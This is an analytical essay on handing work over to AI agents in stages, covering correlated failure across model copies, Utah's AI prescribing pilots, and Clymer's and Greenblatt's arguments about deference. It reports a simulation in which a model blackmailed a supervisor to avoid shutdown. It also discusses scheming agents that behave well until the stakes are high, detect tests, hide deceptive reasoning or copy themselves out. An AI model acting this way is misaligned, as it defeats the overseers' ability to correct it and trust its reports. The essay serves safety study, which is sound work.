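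The chance that many copies fail together is much harder to manage. If an organisation has 200 administrators, each with an independent 1% chance of abusing their access in a given year, two will do so on average, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in 10,000. If it replaces them with 200 copies of one model that has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every copy misbehave, the average is still two a year. But in 99 years out of 100 none of them misbehaves, and in the other year all 200 do so at once. Most organisations could cope with two bad administrators, but 200 might destroy an organisation. A long run of quiet years is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be with people, because the organisation is in effect observing one administrator instead of 200.

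Buying models from different developers should help, but perhaps less than hoped. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into simulated companies. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down, and other developers' models did similar things in the same situation. The models are now old and the scenarios were artificial, but the results suggest that models from different developers can share a weakness.

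Anthropic's February report describes serious sabotage as "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with as little oversight as senior technical employees get. The likelihood depends on whether the models have dangerous goals and how well people monitor them. Many companies oversee a trusted system administrator about this lightly, and giving an agent the job on the same terms would create the conditions the report describes.

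An organisation can withdraw every copy of a faulty agent at once, but if those copies run the network, there may be nobody left to run it. An organisation that delegates administration needs enough people who still know how the systems work, practise running them by hand, and have logins the agents can't revoke.

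## Choosing the order in which functions are handed over

An organisation that keeps enough skilled staff to take a function back can delegate one function at a time and learn from each. Oversight works best on contained research, less well on live security work, and worst on governance (decisions about priorities, rules and who holds power in a company or state). This suggests delegating them in that order. But some functions that are risky to delegate may be even riskier to neglect, and a mistake in contained work can affect everything people later build on it.

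### The case for research first

People can hold back research until they have checked it, and most mistakes waste little more than computing time. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems speed it up further. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already manage to prepare for more capable ones. He calls this "AI for AI safety", and it includes alignment research, stronger cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AI systems, and technology for checking that other developers keep to an agreement. Starting soon matters because the capability loop could outrun the safety loop.

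Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. He calls the stage beyond it the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He acknowledges that the sweet spot may not exist, may pass too quickly to matter, or may be wasted because developers fail to get useful work from the systems.

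As Carlsmith understands their view, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the whole approach is mistaken because AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment. They believe people would first need to enhance their own abilities, which would probably require a long global pause. Agents now complete many of OpenAI's research tasks unaided, so it is hard to maintain that they are unhelpful, but whether they are safe depends on which research they do.

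A more serious objection to putting research first is that research on successor systems may carry the highest stakes. A security agent that misuses its access can do great damage, but people will usually know that something has gone wrong. The misalignment cycle, in which agents pass faults on to their successors, could leave a fault in the next model that nobody finds until that model has more power.

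Different parts of research should be handed over at different times. Experiments on small models can come first, while decisions about how to train a successor, and whether it is safe, belong near the end. Delaying those decisions gives up some of the benefit of delegating research, because safety research matters largely through its effect on later models. People would have to check each important result before using it to train a later model, which would limit how fast the safety loop could run.

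### The case for early security work

If someone steals a company's most capable model, its control protocols don't protect anyone from the copy. The thief can run it without monitors or a sandbox and train it to behave worse. A model that copied itself to an outside server would escape the same restrictions. Either event could undo years of careful delegation, which is a good reason not to leave security until the research is finished. In Redwood Research's essay on deference, Ryan Greenblatt argues that by the time AI systems are capable enough for people to defer to them, the dangers of theft and insider misuse are probably already very large, so strong defences should be in place by then.

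Early protection also helps for longer. Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each month that someone steals its model. Over two years, the chance of at least one theft is 38%. If a security agent halves the monthly risk from the seventh month on, the two-year chance falls to 26%. If the agent starts a year later than that, the chance falls only to 35%.

The main objection to giving the agent security work early is that it might steal the model or help someone else steal it. The break-ins during cyber tests in 2026 make this a serious worry. In the example, starting in the seventh month is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent causes a theft is below about one in six. If the agent reduced the monthly risk by only a tenth, the limit would be under 4%. The case for starting early therefore depends on how much the agent improves security, as well as on how much people trust it.

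A company can improve those odds by starting with work that needs no live access, such as finding flaws in a copy of the software that guards the model. Carlsmith suggests that AI labour might radically improve the world's cybersecurity if it could formally verify enough code. People can also protect the model without relying on an agent, for example by limiting how much data the servers holding it can send out. If the model takes up two terabytes and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, copying it over the network would take 200 days.

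### The case for governance last

Governance decisions are hard to check because people disagree about what they want as well as about what will happen. They can also be hard to reverse. An agent that set a laboratory's safety policy could loosen its own limits, as can an agent that administers permissions.

Even in Greenblatt's account of successful deference, people keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how the world should be governed. The AI systems would follow the orders of some group of people, be honest with that group, and not interfere with its power to change their instructions. If AI systems were ready for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later systems were good enough. But Greenblatt expects human work to become too slow eventually, and he doubts that keeping only the highest-level decisions would make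 deference much easier to do safely. That seems right, because people who depend on AI advice for those decisions still need the advice to be good.

One objection to leaving governance until last is that governments may need AI help early. Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI systems could help with coordination before they are capable enough to help with alignment research. If companies automate their research while regulators still read every report unaided, the regulators will understand less and less of what they regulate.

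Organizations should delegate analysis to AI well before they delegate authority. A regulator's agent, for example, could compare a company's safety claims with its test records and list the discrepancies, and officials could check each one. Officials would still have to look for discrepancies the agent left out, and they would decide whether the company could release its model.

The table shows the order that seems most sensible within each function.

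| When | Research | Security | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Proofs on harmless subjects and experiments on small models | Finding flaws in copied software and drafting fixes | Comparing documents and listing discrepancies |
| Later, with evidence from similar work | Writing code for training larger models | Installing approved fixes and using narrow emergency powers | Drafting rules and monitoring compliance |
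| Last, if ever | Deciding how to train a successor and whether it is safe | Controlling the credentials that protect the most capable models | Deciding how much power AI systems should have |

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing staged delegation in medicine. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes the state's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and a human doctor must write the original prescription.

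In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI also issues the original prescription. Choosing a treatment for a new patient takes more judgement than renewing one, so this pilot sensibly covers far fewer treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can get only acne treatments applied to the skin, and the service doesn't cover severe acne. The AI uses pictures of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can select only from treatments approved in advance.

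Oversight becomes lighter in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the physicians recognise every serious error. If they find none among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 100 prescriptions. If they find none among 600, the corresponding figure is 0.5%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 45% chance of appearing among those 600. The early stages are therefore likely to reveal common errors, but rare ones may not appear until physicians are checking only a sample.

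Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the disagreements were over minor preferences or serious mistakes. There is also commercial pressure to reduce review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, which would pay for very little of a physician's time.

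The legal terms of Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) are a useful model for other delegations. The company's permission covers only the services in its proposal and ends after 12 months unless the agreement is extended. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all the parties, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. By contrast, when organisations give agents standing access, it usually continues until somebody removes it.

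But a state can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration.

Acne treatment is a favourable case for this approach. A physician can look at the same pictures as the AI, a patient can usually stop using a cream that causes trouble, and later cases will probably resemble the early ones. Few security or governance roles have all these advantages. The AI can also do little wrong except choose badly from a short list, so the pilot can show whether it is competent but reveals almost nothing about how it would behave with more power.

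### What would justify a wider delegation

Before an organisation widens a delegation, it should have evidence from very similar work done with similar access. A thousand good drafts of firewall rules are evidence that an agent can write them, but not that it would responsibly use the power to install them. Close review should start again when the task changes. Utah's pilot with Doctronic does this to some extent. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A new model should also start a new record, even if it has the same name and job as the old one.

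A clean record is weak evidence if reviewers miss most of the harmless faults that the organisation plants to test them. Before the organisation delegates more, someone should have practised undoing the agent's work under realistic conditions and without the agent's help. At least some of the people who judge the evidence should have nothing to gain from wider delegation. It helps to decide beforehand which results would lead the organisation to narrow the agent's access again, because access is harder to withdraw once staff depend on the agent.

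Even if an agent meets all these conditions in low-stakes work, its record isn't enough to tell how it would behave when the stakes are high. Suppose a company thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent is sound and never causes harm, a 20% chance that it is careless and causes harm in one action out of 100, and a 5% chance that it is selective and behaves perfectly until it has a great deal to gain. The agent then completes 500 low-stakes actions, and reviewers who miss nothing find no harm.

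A careless agent would have only a 0.7% chance of such a record, so the company can almost rule carelessness out. But a selective agent would produce the same record as a sound one. The chance that the agent is selective is now

0.05 ÷ (0.75 + 0.20 × 0.99^500 + 0.05) ≈ 6.2%

The chance that the agent misbehaves selectively has risen slightly from the assumed 5%, because the record ruled out carelessness and left only two possibilities: selective misbehaviour and a sound agent. Another 5,000 low-stakes actions would barely change it. Whatever the starting figure, no amount of low-stakes work can reduce the chance of selective misbehaviour relative to the chance that the agent is sound.

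The company needs evidence that would distinguish the two. It could test the agent in situations where betrayal appears to benefit it, or study the model's internal workings for signs of deception. Both methods are still unreliable, partly because models often detect tests. Ordinary business is unlikely to supply the evidence either. Greenblatt points out that a scheming AI that bides its time looks as good as any other, and possibly better, so companies have little short-term commercial reason to solve the problem.

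A company can still raise the stakes gradually, so that at each step the company could survive the worst thing the agent could do. This limits the loss if the agent betrays the company early, but it gives less protection against an agent that is willing to wait for the last step.

### Clymer's three kinds of handover

A company that keeps delegating more functions may reach one that it cannot check and cannot risk losing. Clymer considers what could justify delegating beyond that point. His milestone is an AI that people trust to replace human researchers. He counts a developer as having handed over once AI agents do most of its internal research on AI software and human oversight has little effect on safety.

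Clymer describes three strategies, which a developer could combine:

- **One-time handover.** People build an AI system and trust it with all the remaining work of creating safe superintelligence.
- **Iterated handover.** People build a system that they trust to create a more capable successor. That system later hands the work over to its successor, and so on.
- **An AI advisor.** People ask a system whether they should trust it with either of those tasks. The system may run experiments before it answers.

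A one-time handover is the most demanding option for the system people build, because it has to remain trustworthy through work far beyond anything they tested. An iterated handover makes each step smaller. An AI advisor can help people notice considerations they missed, but a scheming advisor would have a strong reason to recommend itself. Clymer would therefore want people to understand for themselves what the later work involves.

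Clymer compares each handover with continued human oversight, instead of asking whether it is safe in absolute terms. The AI agents would have to be more trustworthy than the people they replace, and more capable in every respect that matters for the task. He expects capability to be easier to establish. A developer could, for example, remove a year's safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. To show that the agents are trustworthy, the developer has to show that their good behaviour in tests would continue throughout the real work.

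Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and collude, but similar agents are more likely to go wrong together. Clymer proposes, among other safeguards, having agents check one another so that several would have to misbehave at nearly the same time to escape notice. He regards this as a second layer of defence, not a replacement for alignment.

Critics have asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Clymer replies that if each system is only slightly more capable than the one that built it, the builder can concentrate on making sure its successor isn't faking good behaviour. The difficulty is then to show that the first system isn't faking. If people train it whenever they detect deceptive reasoning, they may only teach it to hide that reasoning better.

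A long chain of handovers can be risky even if each step is small. If each of ten handovers has a 5% chance of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. If each system instead halves the risk of the next handover, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance rises to about 90%. An iterated handover is therefore much more likely to succeed if trustworthy systems make their successors more trustworthy, but nobody yet knows whether they would.

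### Greenblatt's case for limited deference

Greenblatt calls the hoped-for situation a "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems in the basin would be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, so the first system wouldn't have to be perfect. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to achieve.

He considers such a risky plan because he thinks control won't last. A sufficiently capable AI could defeat the restrictions people place on it, and well before then, developers who insist on checking everything will fall behind those who don't. He also thinks deferring on some tasks while keeping control of others will probably matter long before full deference.

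If people do defer fully to AI systems, Greenblatt thinks they should do so when the systems are only slightly more capable than needed to automate safety research, implement its results and make strategic decisions. That probably means systems about as able as the best human experts, though much faster. Less capable systems are less likely to scheme, easier to supervise and less able to seize power if they are misaligned. They also do less harm if someone steals or misuses them.

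Greenblatt argues against waiting for a smarter system to finish the safety work sooner, because the AI's speed is unlikely to be what holds the work up. If people need several months to make a handover safe, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than they do. The first system can also spend a long time deciding whether to hand over to a more capable one.

Greenblatt acknowledges a gap in the plan. An AI good enough to defer to might have to learn from small amounts of information as well as a top expert does. With that ability and far more data than any person could study, it might quickly become much more capable than people in many fields. Extremely dangerous systems could then exist before any system was ready for deference.

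Greenblatt thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare, but he mostly sets it aside, assuming that developers have dealt with it separately. This assumption, which a control protocol can't make, qualifies his estimate that a good start would probably give the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the later risks, even with only about a month's lead.

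He also warns that deferring in a rush poses "huge risks", and he would much prefer to buy more time for safety work. When to defer depends on the alternatives as well as on how safe deference is, so a developer that was running out of time might reasonably defer to an AI it didn't trust, perhaps even, in the extreme case, one that was probably scheming. He doesn't know how to estimate the chance that deference would go well, and he worries that a company might ignore an AI that advised it to slow down. Given these warnings, his argument is weak support for deferring soon and much stronger support for preparing now, so that developers don't have to decide in a hurry.

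### Competition, waiting and permanent human control

A company that reviews its agents carefully may lose customers, staff and influence to one that doesn't. The careful company can argue that falling behind would be worse for safety, because a less careful company would lead. Greenblatt takes this argument seriously, but warns that companies may use safety as an excuse to keep making their models more capable. If every company considers itself the careful one, they could all use this argument to justify going faster.

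In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would apply to all frontier developers. It would provide for outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The proposed wait fits the order in this section well, because it restricts work on successors while leaving a new model free to do other jobs. People could use the time to repeat important experiments and try the model on contained work. A wait of two or three months isn't excessive, given that warnings OpenAI staff saw in late May 2026 still hadn't reached the right people in early July. But if a model behaves well only until it has something to gain, waiting won't reveal this unless people also have tests that can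 expose it.

One company would find it hard to wait alone. If each generation takes six months to build and the wait adds three, then in 18 months a company that waits builds two generations and a rival that doesn't builds three. A law could remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not relative to developers elsewhere. It could also benefit established companies if smaller ones couldn't afford to comply. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. This concern doesn't make the wait useless, even if it is partly true, but it is a good reason not to let the companies alone decide who must wait and when the wait can end.

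Carlsmith sees some advantage in saving a limited ability to slow down until AI systems are useful enough to spend the extra time on safety research. However, slowing down earlier could give companies and governments practice. He also thinks people are right to doubt developers who rush toward dangerous capabilities and promise to stop at the last moment. A modest delay that starts soon would at least show whether companies comply while failure would do less harm.

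On November 30, 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

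A requirement that people "always" keep control of AI is stricter than a careful order of delegation, which treats most limits as temporary. Full deference would violate this requirement if "control" means that people can check an AI's important decisions. If it means only that they can overrule or replace the AI, Greenblatt's plan could comply, since its goal is systems that remain under the authority of some group of people.

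The weaker meaning is easier to reconcile with rapid progress, but it could leave people with only formal control. Officials who depend on an AI for information may never learn that they have a reason to overrule it. A treaty that promised permanent human control would therefore need to protect independent sources of information and the skills to use them, as well as the legal right to switch a system off.
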